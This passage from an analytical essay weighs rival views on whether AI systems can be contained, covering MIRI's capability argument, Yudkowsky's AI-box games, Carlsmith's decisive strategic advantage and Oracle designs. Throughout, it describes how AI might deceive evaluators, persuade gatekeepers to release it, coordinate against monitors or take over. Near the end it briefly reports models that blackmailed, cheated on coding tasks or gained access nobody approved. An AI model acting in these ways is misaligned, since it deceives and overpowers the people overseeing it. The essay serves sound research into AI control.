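The requirement that systems prove themselves in minor jobs has a different weakness. It would catch the robot that stole paperclips, because the robot would misbehave in plain view. But a power-seeking system could behave well in every minor job, just as it could in a test, and then be given major ones because of its good record. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, called deceptive alignment, and consider it an ordinary though important engineering problem. They point out that evaluators already test for deception and that advances in AI help detect it. Defenders can also examine the inside of a system, which they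 can't do with a human suspect.

These methods may work, but they all try to discover a system's propensities, and restricting access was appealing partly because it seemed to make this unnecessary. If people widen a system's access because it behaved well, they need to know why it did.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an online forum, objects to a different step in the argument. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument extends to a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they say they do not know what comes after it. They do not claim that AI could be contained however capable it became.

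### Scott Alexander's reply

The writer Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Alexander and his colleagues, answers Narayanan and Kapoor in detail. They agree that control is an important part of a safety plan while AI is close to human level, because it gives researchers time to find something better. They also agree that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But they think that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that ordinary controls will not hold against the resulting systems.

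To explain why, Alexander borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else, but Mossad will find another way in. In ordinary computer security, defenders can assume that their spam filter isn't working against them, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that no hacker will overturn the legal system that makes hacking a crime. Intelligence agencies can't make all of these assumptions, so they also work hard to make sure their own employees aren't enemy spies. Alexander thinks a superintelligent AI would call for the same approach, which for AI means alignment.

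The most serious objection to the granted-power view is that an AI system could attack the limits on its power. This doesn't prove that every limit would fail, since even an intelligence agency like Mossad can't get into a building it doesn't know exists. But defences that work against phishing might not work against a system that could attack the people and institutions that maintain them.

Alexander also rejects the idea that careful institutions will decide how quickly AI gains power. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that the ones that matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already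 use their latest models in their own work. He argues that once they had a superintelligent system, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and remove the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover the military.

Alexander cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as evidence that companies don't always make systems prove themselves first. After an update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and after they restored it, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

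Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to respond point by point. Recursive self-improvement is crucial to Alexander's argument, but they do not think it would produce superintelligence, because it wouldn't remove the external bottlenecks. They also object that he treats human ability as fixed by biology, since they had argued that people become more capable as their tools improve.

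They have a point about part of Alexander's reply. They complain that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, and Alexander answers that size is hard to define too, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human being. This defends the idea of superintelligence, but it doesn't address their claim that intelligence without tools and institutions gives little power.

The two sides measure adoption differently. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included writing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and a doctor who does that still makes the decision. Neither figure is much evidence about the danger of a takeover, because a single careless company could cause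 one even if most doctors remained cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not answer the comparison with Mossad in the guide. They repeat that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem "particularly hard". They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. This concession fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because recursive self-improvement would threaten the thesis much less if a better technical design could not overcome the external limits.

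Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control also depends on an assumption that has little to do with access. In the original essay, they call control "much more tractable" provided that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI to help them. This condition concerns relative capability, and it assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that it will be. In one branch of their scenario, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI system for protection against the other country's, and the two systems make a deal.

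## The view that enough capability suffices whatever access is granted

Alexander's comparison with Mossad suggests that a capable enough AI system could defeat ordinary security. On the capability view, it could defeat any restriction that still left it useful. The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

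1. A useful AI system must have some output that affects people or machines.
2. Any such output offers some way to gain further resources.
3. A sufficiently capable system will find these ways, including ones its designers did not foresee.
4. Therefore, a limit on access only raises the capability that a system needs to become dangerous.

The first premise is close to true by definition, because an output that affected nothing would be useless. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the institute's summary of its case, accepts that people could make a superintelligent system harmless by burying it deep underground, with no network connection or human contact. But that system would be useless too, and companies build AI because they want it to change the world.

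The second and third premises are empirical. The second is very broad, since it covers a system that writes long reports for a government as well as one that can only answer yes or no. The third depends on how much extra skill helps and on what "sufficiently capable" means.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a system that can gain some resources may be unable to gain enough to cause irreversible harm. In the procedure for calculating reach, one round might add an email account and the next might add nothing. The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that the system can keep gaining resources until it has all it needs to cause such harm.

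On the chart of capability and access, the conclusion means that the boundary of the critical regime drops to minimal access at some level of capability. But that level could be far beyond anything developers will ever build, in which case withholding access works in practice and the capability view is true but irrelevant.

All of this concerns what a system could do, and whether it would do it depends on its propensities. MIRI argues separately that systems that can carry out long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently, and that resources help with almost any goal.

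### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tested a version of the second premise with a game. He thought a superhuman AI would persuade its programmers to let it out, even if it were kept in sealed hardware and could communicate only with them, by text. He was answering people who thought these restrictions would contain it. He offered to play the AI against anyone who was sure they could keep saying no, while they played the "gatekeeper", who decides whether to release it. They would talk in private for at least two hours, and he would pay them if he failed.

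He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes and reported winning one and losing two.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future ones. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a design that a real AI could use to free itself.

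This last rule might make the game harder for the AI player than the real situation would be for an AI. A real system could gain influence by giving answers that people found useful, without anyone deciding to release it. A superintelligent system would presumably also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper must decide alone, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree. If the gatekeeper asks to test a supposed cure for cancer, the AI player announces the result.

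Only the players know why the gatekeepers gave in, because the rules forbid them to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected people who read a transcript to say that they wouldn't have been convinced, and to go on thinking they were immune. In a later post, *shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes several readers' reactions, including one reader's view that either the tests were faked or he had "creepy mind-control powers".

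Without a transcript, nobody can check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might release the AI because a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously. That would be reasonable in a game, where nothing dangerous gets out, but it would not justify releasing a real AI.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they show that at least some people who are sure they would refuse can be persuaded. They don't show how often this would happen, and controlled experiments on persuasion are better evidence of that. A gatekeeper who has no means of connecting the system to a network also can't do it, however skilfully the system persuades him. The system would then have to persuade him to persuade somebody else.

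### From Bostrom to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the problem more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), dividing methods of control into two classes. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises them. "Motivation selection" means giving an AI goals that suit people. The other class, "capability control", is confusingly named because it includes restrictions on access. Its methods are boxing the system, making it depend on rewards that people control, setting tripwires that shut it down, and "stunting" it with poor hardware or data. Only stunting directly reduces capability in the sense used here.

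Bostrom found weaknesses in all these methods. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he argued that even a minimal communication channel could not fully guarantee safety. This is a weaker claim than the second premise, because a precaution can make harm unlikely without ruling it out, as backup generators do for hospitals during power cuts.

He also explained why a system with no interest in power for its own sake might still seek it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The goal sounds harmless, but in his scenario the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to help with the calculation.

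Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They compare a war against it to one between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army. Kraus (2025) reviews the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

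The cavalry comparison supports the third premise. Officers in 1825 could not have prepared for weapons nobody had imagined, and the designers of a restriction can likewise block only the uses of an output that they think of. But the modern army in the comparison already has its weapons, while an isolated AI system would have only designs for them until somebody built them.

MIRI no longer considers it very important whether a system could escape from a sealed box, because companies are already giving AI the access it needs to have a large effect. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this point, since it concerns the power AI is given. They disagree with MIRI about whether giving a superintelligent system less access would keep people safe.

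### Is the argument true by definition?

If "sufficiently capable" means "capable enough to succeed", the third premise is empty, because it would be true of anything. In that sense, a sufficiently skilled burglar could open a bank vault with a feather, but this gives banks no reason to worry.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending the book against a critical review, comes close to this problem. It explains that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. If somebody built one, a takeover would follow almost by definition. The essay defines "it" this way for a good reason, to argue that experience with weaker systems isn't experience with systems strong enough to take over. But the definition can't also establish that a system with superhuman mental abilities would be strong enough to take over.

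Defenders can avoid the problem by describing the capability without mentioning takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they define superintelligence as exceeding every human at almost every mental task. As a minimum, MIRI compares such a system to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing almost 200 years of thinking every week. Whether these scientists could escape a particular box is an empirical question, and for some boxes the answer might be no.

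### Does more intelligence keep helping?

Capability alone might not make an AI system dangerous if intelligence has diminishing returns, but MIRI argues that human ability is nowhere near the ceiling. In about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game from nothing and surpassed every human player in three days.

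Noughts and crosses, unlike Go, leaves almost no room for skill. A superintelligent player could not beat a careful child, because either player can force a draw. Some security problems are similar. If a lock has a random six-digit code and offers no clues to it, a superintelligent system's first guess has the same one-in-a-million chance as anyone else's.

MIRI replies that the real world offers far more options than chess, so people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them. This argument is strong for a system with a bank account and an internet connection, but weaker for one with minimal access, because restrictions work by removing options. The capability view is correct only if even the tightest restrictions that leave a system useful also leave it enough options to find a way out that people didn't anticipate.

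Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book, an AI called Sable overcomes one obstacle after another on its way to taking over. Kraus points out that people could make each obstacle harder. For example, AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast language models could read everything a more capable system wrote and look for signs of malice. A defender of the capability view can accept this and reply that it only raises the capability Sable would need. Kraus's examples don't show whether people could raise it beyond what an AI could reach.

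The time experiments take, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits, could also hold a system back. MIRI concedes part of this point, noting that a car a hundred times faster doesn't let its owner buy groceries a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest goes on thinking. If a system thinks s times faster than people do, it finishes the project

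1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. If half the time is waiting, thinking 10,000 times faster only doubles the speed of the project.

MIRI answers that better thinkers need fewer experiments. Engineers who design space probes can't run many tests, so they plan carefully and use cheap simulations. A system for which every test is slow could plan every project this way. If better planning removed nine-tenths of the waiting in the example, the project would go about 20 times faster, which would be an enormous advantage but far short of 10,000. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. He accepts that the gains could be very large but doubts that they would make every invention easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

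The need for experiments is a bigger obstacle for an isolated system, which has to ask people to run them. Those people can refuse, take their time or notice something odd about the request.

### Question-answering systems with narrow outputs

If the danger comes through a system's output, developers could try to make that output very narrow. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyse an "Oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions, and find that even this approach presents considerable challenges. According to the LessWrong entry *oracle ai*, they consider physical security, the risk that the Oracle will manipulate its users, and which questions would be safe to ask.

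Narrowing a system's output limits how much it can influence people, but also how much it can help them. Suppose the six researchers have a list of 1,024 chemical compounds and want to know which is most likely to make a good antibiotic. They allow the system to reply only with a number from 1 to 1,024. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, each reply carries at most ten bits of information, whereas a 2,000-character report written in an alphabet of 32 symbols could carry 10,000 bits.

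Ten bits are too few to encode a persuasive argument, a computer program, a description of a compound that isn't on the list, or an explanation of why the chosen compound should work. In general, an output of b bits lets the system choose among at most 2ᵇ messages. Each bit the researchers remove halves that number, but they can't remove only the harmful messages.

Like empowerment, the number of bits doesn't measure what is at stake, and a single bit could launch a missile. The researchers in the antibiotic example are much safer, because they wrote the list themselves and would test the chosen compound before giving it to anyone. They also have to count the bits in all the replies together, since ten bits a day for a year add up to 3,650 bits, about as much as 730 characters of text.

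Even a short answer can be valuable. If a system is asked to pick a compound from a numbered list, its answer is a single number, and the right one could save many lives. This is a problem for the second premise, because it is hard to see how a system could gain control of anything by picking a number from a harmless list. Researchers who prepare a good list may be able to get a useful answer without giving the system much influence.

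If developers limited a system to a few bits of output, they would have to do much of the creative work themselves. MIRI claims that nobody could safely use a misaligned superintelligence for any complex operation in the real world, and complex work usually requires long outputs that people can't list in advance. Ten bits might be enough to identify a promising drug, but not to describe the design of a new one or the software to run a factory. To get those, developers would have to allow longer outputs and check them, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than the people checking.

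Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs that they argue would not manipulate their users into releasing them. One is a low-bandwidth Oracle, whose safety comes from limiting how much information it can transmit. The other is a counterfactual Oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. Manipulation would be pointless without a reader, so this Oracle could give longer answers. But its safety depends on its incentives working as intended, so that it has no reason to misuse its output. People would therefore again need to know something about its propensities.

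The Alignment Forum's entry, also called *oracle ai*, describes another doubt about whether an Oracle could be passive. Very few of the things an Oracle could believe are correct, so it must have some way to select the correct ones. According to the entry, this makes it an optimiser with a goal. But selecting correct beliefs doesn't require wanting to change anything outside the system. A pocket calculator also selects one correct answer from many wrong ones. The doubt is more serious for a system that can choose how to do its research, since extra computing power would often help it find the answer.

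### The computability result

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented their work to the public. The theorem is correct, but it proves something much weaker.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish, and others run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a general test for harm would make such a procedure possible:

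1. Suppose that a test could always determine whether any given program, run on any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, performs a harmful action.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so the new program does harm if T finishes and does none if T runs forever.
4. The harm test would therefore reveal whether T finishes. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the harm test can't exist.

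The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but not a proof that one particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

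Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, so predicting its behaviour would mean predicting that of every program. CSER replies that engineers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program by hand, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER acknowledges that a complicated system might still be very hard to predict in practice.

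A container could also work with an imperfect test. The theorem concerns a controller that blocks all harmful programs and allows all harmless ones. It doesn't rule out a more cautious controller that allows only programs proven harmless. Such a controller would also block many harmless programs, which would make the system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that approximate solutions might make the chance of error arbitrarily small, though never zero.

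The proof is especially weak support for the capability view partly because it has little to do with intelligence. The halting problem already arises for simple programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of ordinary programs without a formal guarantee of safety. They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they published, nobody knew whether any machine with five internal states could write more symbols than the best one known. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none could, settling a particular case of a problem that has no general solution.

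Second, Alfonseca and colleagues assume in their proof that the machine can do harm, because its programming language includes an explicit operation that harms people. The theorem therefore doesn't address the dispute over access, which is about whether developers can withhold every such operation and whether a capable system could obtain one anyway.

Later papers apply the same mathematics to alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can certify that a fully general system will behave safely on every possible input. It notes that this result covers only what a program does, so people can still verify facts about how it was built, such as the size of its description. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) want developers to choose designs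 that guarantee alignment from the start, including a guarantee that the system always stops, because nobody can test an arbitrary finished model for alignment.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence. All are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. The three argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, though they don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

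Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and that developers keep giving these systems new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plan to poison everyone, but that isn't a plausible explanation without specific evidence.

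Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in the book's online appendix, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. They take these cases as signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think the cases suggest the opposite, because blackmail and cheating are very human. This disagreement matters little for the capability view because, as one reader replied when their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

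Most of this dispute is about propensity, but the same charge applies to the argument about outputs. Whenever a system stays within its restrictions, a defender can say that it wasn't capable enough yet, so no number of contained systems would count against the argument.

Another reader defended arguing from logic because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. He also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. He is right that people can have good reasons to expect something that has never happened. But the argument depends on the premise that every useful output offers a way to gain resources, and logic can't establish that premise.

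Researchers can test one prediction of the argument now. If restrictions only raise the capability a system needs, more capable models should gain more unauthorised access than weaker ones from the same starting point. Researchers could put successive models in the same restricted environment and compare how much unauthorised access each gains. Incidents with deployed systems are also relevant. If much more capable models gained no more access than their predecessors, this would be evidence against the second premise.

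A positive result would be harder to interpret. Models might get steadily better at widening their access when they start with a network connection and tools, but make no progress through a ten-bit channel. To test directly whether any system could get from minimal access to irreversible harm, somebody would have to build a system that might be capable of it and see whether the restrictions held.

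## The view that danger depends on the balance between AI and everyone else

On the balance view, a system is in the critical regime if an attempt by it to disempower humanity would succeed against the world as it is at the time, including the world's armies, security teams and other AI systems. There is therefore no fixed level of capability or granted power at which a system becomes dangerous. Carlsmith reasons this way when he argues that people could stop any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough relative to it.

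In Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy, a cavalry regiment loses to a modern army because the regiment's side has had no chance to modernise. Carlsmith points out, however, that somewhat weaker AI systems will already exist by the time the first superintelligent system is built, and the company that builds it will probably have used them to improve its security and look for gaps in its monitoring. Rival companies will have strong systems too. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast.

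### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AI systems have to act and whether they have to work together. Capability and granted power both contribute to all four, though he does not separate the two within each kind.

| Kind | What it means | What capability adds | What granted power adds | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
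| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents. | The agent can copy or improve itself faster than others can respond. | The agent starts with control of weapons, factories or computers. | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough. |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so. | The agents can plan together without people noticing. | Police, military and security work puts much of the world's power in the group's hands. | Harder, because people may need some of these agents to restrain the others. |
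| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if enough agents sought it within a short period, even without working together. | Each agent gains more before people can respond. | Many essential services depend on AI at once. | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough. |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if the agents' attempts were spread over a long period. | Agents can hide their gains or resist removal. | People depend on AI so much that they can't replace a system that has turned against them. | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case. |

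Two of Yudkowsky's examples show how capability and granted power can substitute for each other in a unilateral takeover. One system can build molecular machines, and people have authorised it to do so. The other has the same skill but no authorisation, so it must also be clever enough to get onto the internet and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. It therefore needs more capability to reach the same position, which fits the sloping line on the chart.

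Carlsmith's optimism about avoiding unilateral advantages depends partly on what counts as one agent. He first counted copies of a model as a single agent if they shared the same goals and history, but later suggested that it might be simpler to count every copy separately. A takeover by ten thousand copies of one model acting together would be unilateral under the earlier definition and coordinated under the later one. It is much easier to ensure that no single copy could take over than to ensure that all the copies together couldn't.

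### Using AI systems to restrain other AI systems

Coordination advantages are hard to avoid because the obvious defence against one powerful agent is another. Carlsmith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, somebody will build an agent so powerful that people can stop it from taking over only with the help of other powerful agents. Defending against a superhuman hacker, for example, might require a superhuman security system.
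2. To do this job, the guards need a great deal of capability and access of their own.
3. If the guards joined the agent they were guarding against, nobody else might be strong enough to stop them all.

Suppose a company gives an AI guard the authority to shut down any of its servers. This makes it harder for another AI system to take over alone, but it also increases the harm the two could do together.

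Carlsmith thinks the first step is likely but not certain. People could get some help from AI tools that don't act as agents, from software whose behaviour they can verify, and from technologies that favour defenders over attackers. The agents might also be unable to coordinate, for example if people monitored every channel between the guard and the system it watched. Carlsmith considers this defence promising against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but difficult against highly superintelligent systems working in settings that people don't understand. Carlsmith also notes that agents might not need to communicate if each could predict what the other would do.

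No individual could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but a country's soldiers could probably overthrow its government if they all agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much we feel safe from such groups because of their good motives, and how much because of other obstacles. Soldiers disagree with one another, and a plotter can't know who will report him, but copies of one AI model might disagree less.

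A coordination advantage may be hard to prevent, but it may also be hard for the agents to use, because a coordinated takeover requires more to go wrong than a unilateral one. All the necessary agents must be misaligned, and Carlsmith adds that a joint takeover must be worth it to each of them. Agents with different goals would have to share whatever they gain, and some might do better by making a deal with people instead.

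### Takeovers without coordination

One AI system might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers in one country, and another might later do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. The two might compete with each other. If such escapes happened often enough and people couldn't contain them, people could lose power even if no AI system had planned the overall result.

An invented example shows why recovery time matters so much. Ten AI systems each run one of a country's essential services, and the country can cope with losing control of two services at once but not three. Each system has a 1% chance of seizing control of its service in any month, independently of the others. If people regain control by the end of each month, the chance of losing three or more services at once during a year is about 0.14%. If they can't regain control of any service during the year,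 the chance is about 10%.

Fast recovery helps much less if the attempts have a common cause. Suppose an event with a 1% chance each month, such as the outbreak of a war, would lead all ten systems to seize control at once. The country would then have an 11% chance of losing control of them all within a year, even if it could regain control of any one system in a month. Carlsmith mentions wars and natural disasters as possible triggers because they could improve many systems' chances of success at once. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others to act, either because they could share in its success or because its capture would worsen their own position.

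None of these ten systems needs to be especially capable. Correlation advantages can come largely from how much people depend on AI, so of the kinds of advantage, they fit most closely with the view that danger comes from the power an AI is given.

### Shaping motives and shaping options

An agent that could take over might not want to. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", shaping what an AI wants, from "option control", shaping what it can do. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the extremes, where either an AI can be trusted with any amount of power or people are safe however bad its motives are. Societies usually combine both kinds of control, preventing crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

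Option control includes more than limiting the power an AI is given. According to Carlsmith, an AI's options depend on its capabilities, its environment and its model of the world, which determines the options it knows about. If a power station fixes a security flaw, an AI on the same network loses an option even though nobody has changed its access.

Carlsmith illustrates how motives and options combine with an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She would get about $10 million but would have to leave the country and live under a false identity, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to fail, and how happy she is in her job. A simplified formula, which is not Carlsmith's own, says that she will steal if

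p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Here p is her chance of success and A is the value she places on the money in those circumstances. I is her dislike of what she would have to do, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of staying in her job. If A = 10, I = 3, F = 8 and S = 1, she won't steal with a 50% chance of success, but she will if the chance rises above 60%. If she disliked stealing more (I = 9), she wouldn't do it even if she were certain to succeed.

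The balance of power between an AI system and everyone else determines p, the chance that the system would succeed if it tried to take over. As p approaches 1, failure becomes so unlikely that F, how bad the system considers failure, stops mattering. The system's objection to the means of taking over (I) may also shrink, because a system with many routes to power can choose the one it objects to least. Carlsmith thinks this explains why older arguments about AI takeover needed to assume so little about an AI's motives. Those arguments assumed a system that could take over very easily, so even a slight preference for having more power would be enough. If takeover is difficult, the system's aversion to failure and its other motives matter much more.

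This gives people a reason to strengthen even imperfect defences. A defence that reduces the chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 50% still leaves a terrible risk if the AI makes an attempt, but it may deter the AI from trying. However, deterrence works only if the AI weighs its options sensibly and estimates its chances accurately. An overconfident system might attack defences it couldn't defeat.

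### Must AI power come at people's expense?

Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems can gain power without people losing it, contrary to what the picture of a balance suggests. He separates "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the ability to control what others do. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, but her patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to.

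Bales then assumes that AI systems do gain substantial power and asks what would happen to people. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. AI systems could dominate people by exercising illegitimate control over them, incapacitate them by taking away their ability to build good lives, or disenfranchise humanity by taking away its influence over the direction of civilisation. In one of his scenarios, humanity is largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated, because people keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy.

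One argument for danger is that an AI might control people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. Bales observes that this argument works best for systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Even these systems might trade with people rather than attack them, since an attack could fail and people might ally with other AI systems against the attacker. A far stronger system would have little reason to control people, but it might take the resources they need to live. That danger is greatest if its goals are so large and long-term that no amount of resources is enough.

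Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that AI systems will be radically more capable than people and seek power without limit, he considers the case for expecting human disempowerment relatively strong. But he doesn't think anyone has established those assumptions, and writes that "for now, we are uncertain".

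Bales's argument weakens the inference from powerful AI to disempowered people more than it weakens the balance view itself. A cure for cancer could make everyone better off and still give the AI that invented it more influence relative to everyone else. People could become richer every year while losing the ability to stop an AI system that turned against them. Bales's points about trade and limited goals mainly concern the separate question of whether it would turn against them.

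### The state of vulnerability

The "state of vulnerability" described by Stix and colleagues covers both the access a system already has and the access it could acquire independently. The grid model might qualify because the electricity company connected it to the switches, and the laboratory model might qualify because it could persuade a researcher to connect it to the internet. Since the definition depends on a system's capabilities as well as the power it has been given, a developer can't apply it by listing only the system's formal permissions.

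Stix and colleagues' concept also covers failures that involve no attempt to gain power, which they call "pure malfunctions". They give an example from two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain rare string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". A similarly strange error in a system that controlled a weapon could kill people. To include such cases, the balance view needs to compare the damage a failure could do with people's ability to stop it and recover.

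The state of vulnerability is broader than the critical regime, because Stix and colleagues include disasters that people could eventually contain. They think society will probably enter this state and that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control. In their view, any change in a system or its surroundings changes the risk, so every deployment brings another chance of losing control.

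Repeated risks add up, but not always to near certainty. With a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63%. If better defences halved that annual risk every ten years, the total chance of disaster would never exceed about 18%. The argument that disaster is likely therefore depends on whether defences improve faster than the systems they are meant to stop.

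### Can evidence count against the balance view?

The balance view is harder to refute than the other two. A system that gained dangerous access after being given very little power would be evidence against the granted-power view, and a restriction that kept working on ever more capable systems would be evidence against the capability view. A defender of the balance view could explain either result by saying that the balance favoured whichever side prevailed, the system or those restricting it.

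This flexibility is partly a weakness, because if "the balance favours the AI" means only that the AI would win, the view is true by definition, like the claim that a sufficiently capable system can escape from anything. To make the view useful, its defenders have to predict which changes would make a takeover easier. They could predict, for example, that the same model with the same access would succeed less often against better-defended networks. Researchers can test this safely with simulated networks and limited goals. If better defences did not lower the most capable models' success rate, that would support the capability view.

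The view also gives regulators no simple threshold to apply. They can measure the computing power used to train a model, or list the tools it has, but they cannot measure the strength of everyone who might oppose it. The relevant opponents differ from one threat to another. A country with excellent computer security might have no defence against an engineered virus, so a single score for the world's defences would hide the most important weakness.

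Worse, a model can become critical without changing. In the earlier three-step example, the stronger system's chance of causing the harmful outcome within 20 attempts would rise from 12.5% to 93% if the people who had noticed every failure stopped watching, perhaps because a company dismissed its night staff. The model's capability and granted power would be the same as before, so a safety certificate based on those two facts would still look valid, although its assumption that somebody was watching would now be false.

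## Whether capable systems gain access nobody gave them

A safety certificate that lists the access people have granted a system is accurate only if the system has no other access. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government testing body each found that AI agents had gone further than anyone had approved. In all these cases, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the models have. A hacking test needs tools and a target, so all the agents started with well more than minimal access.

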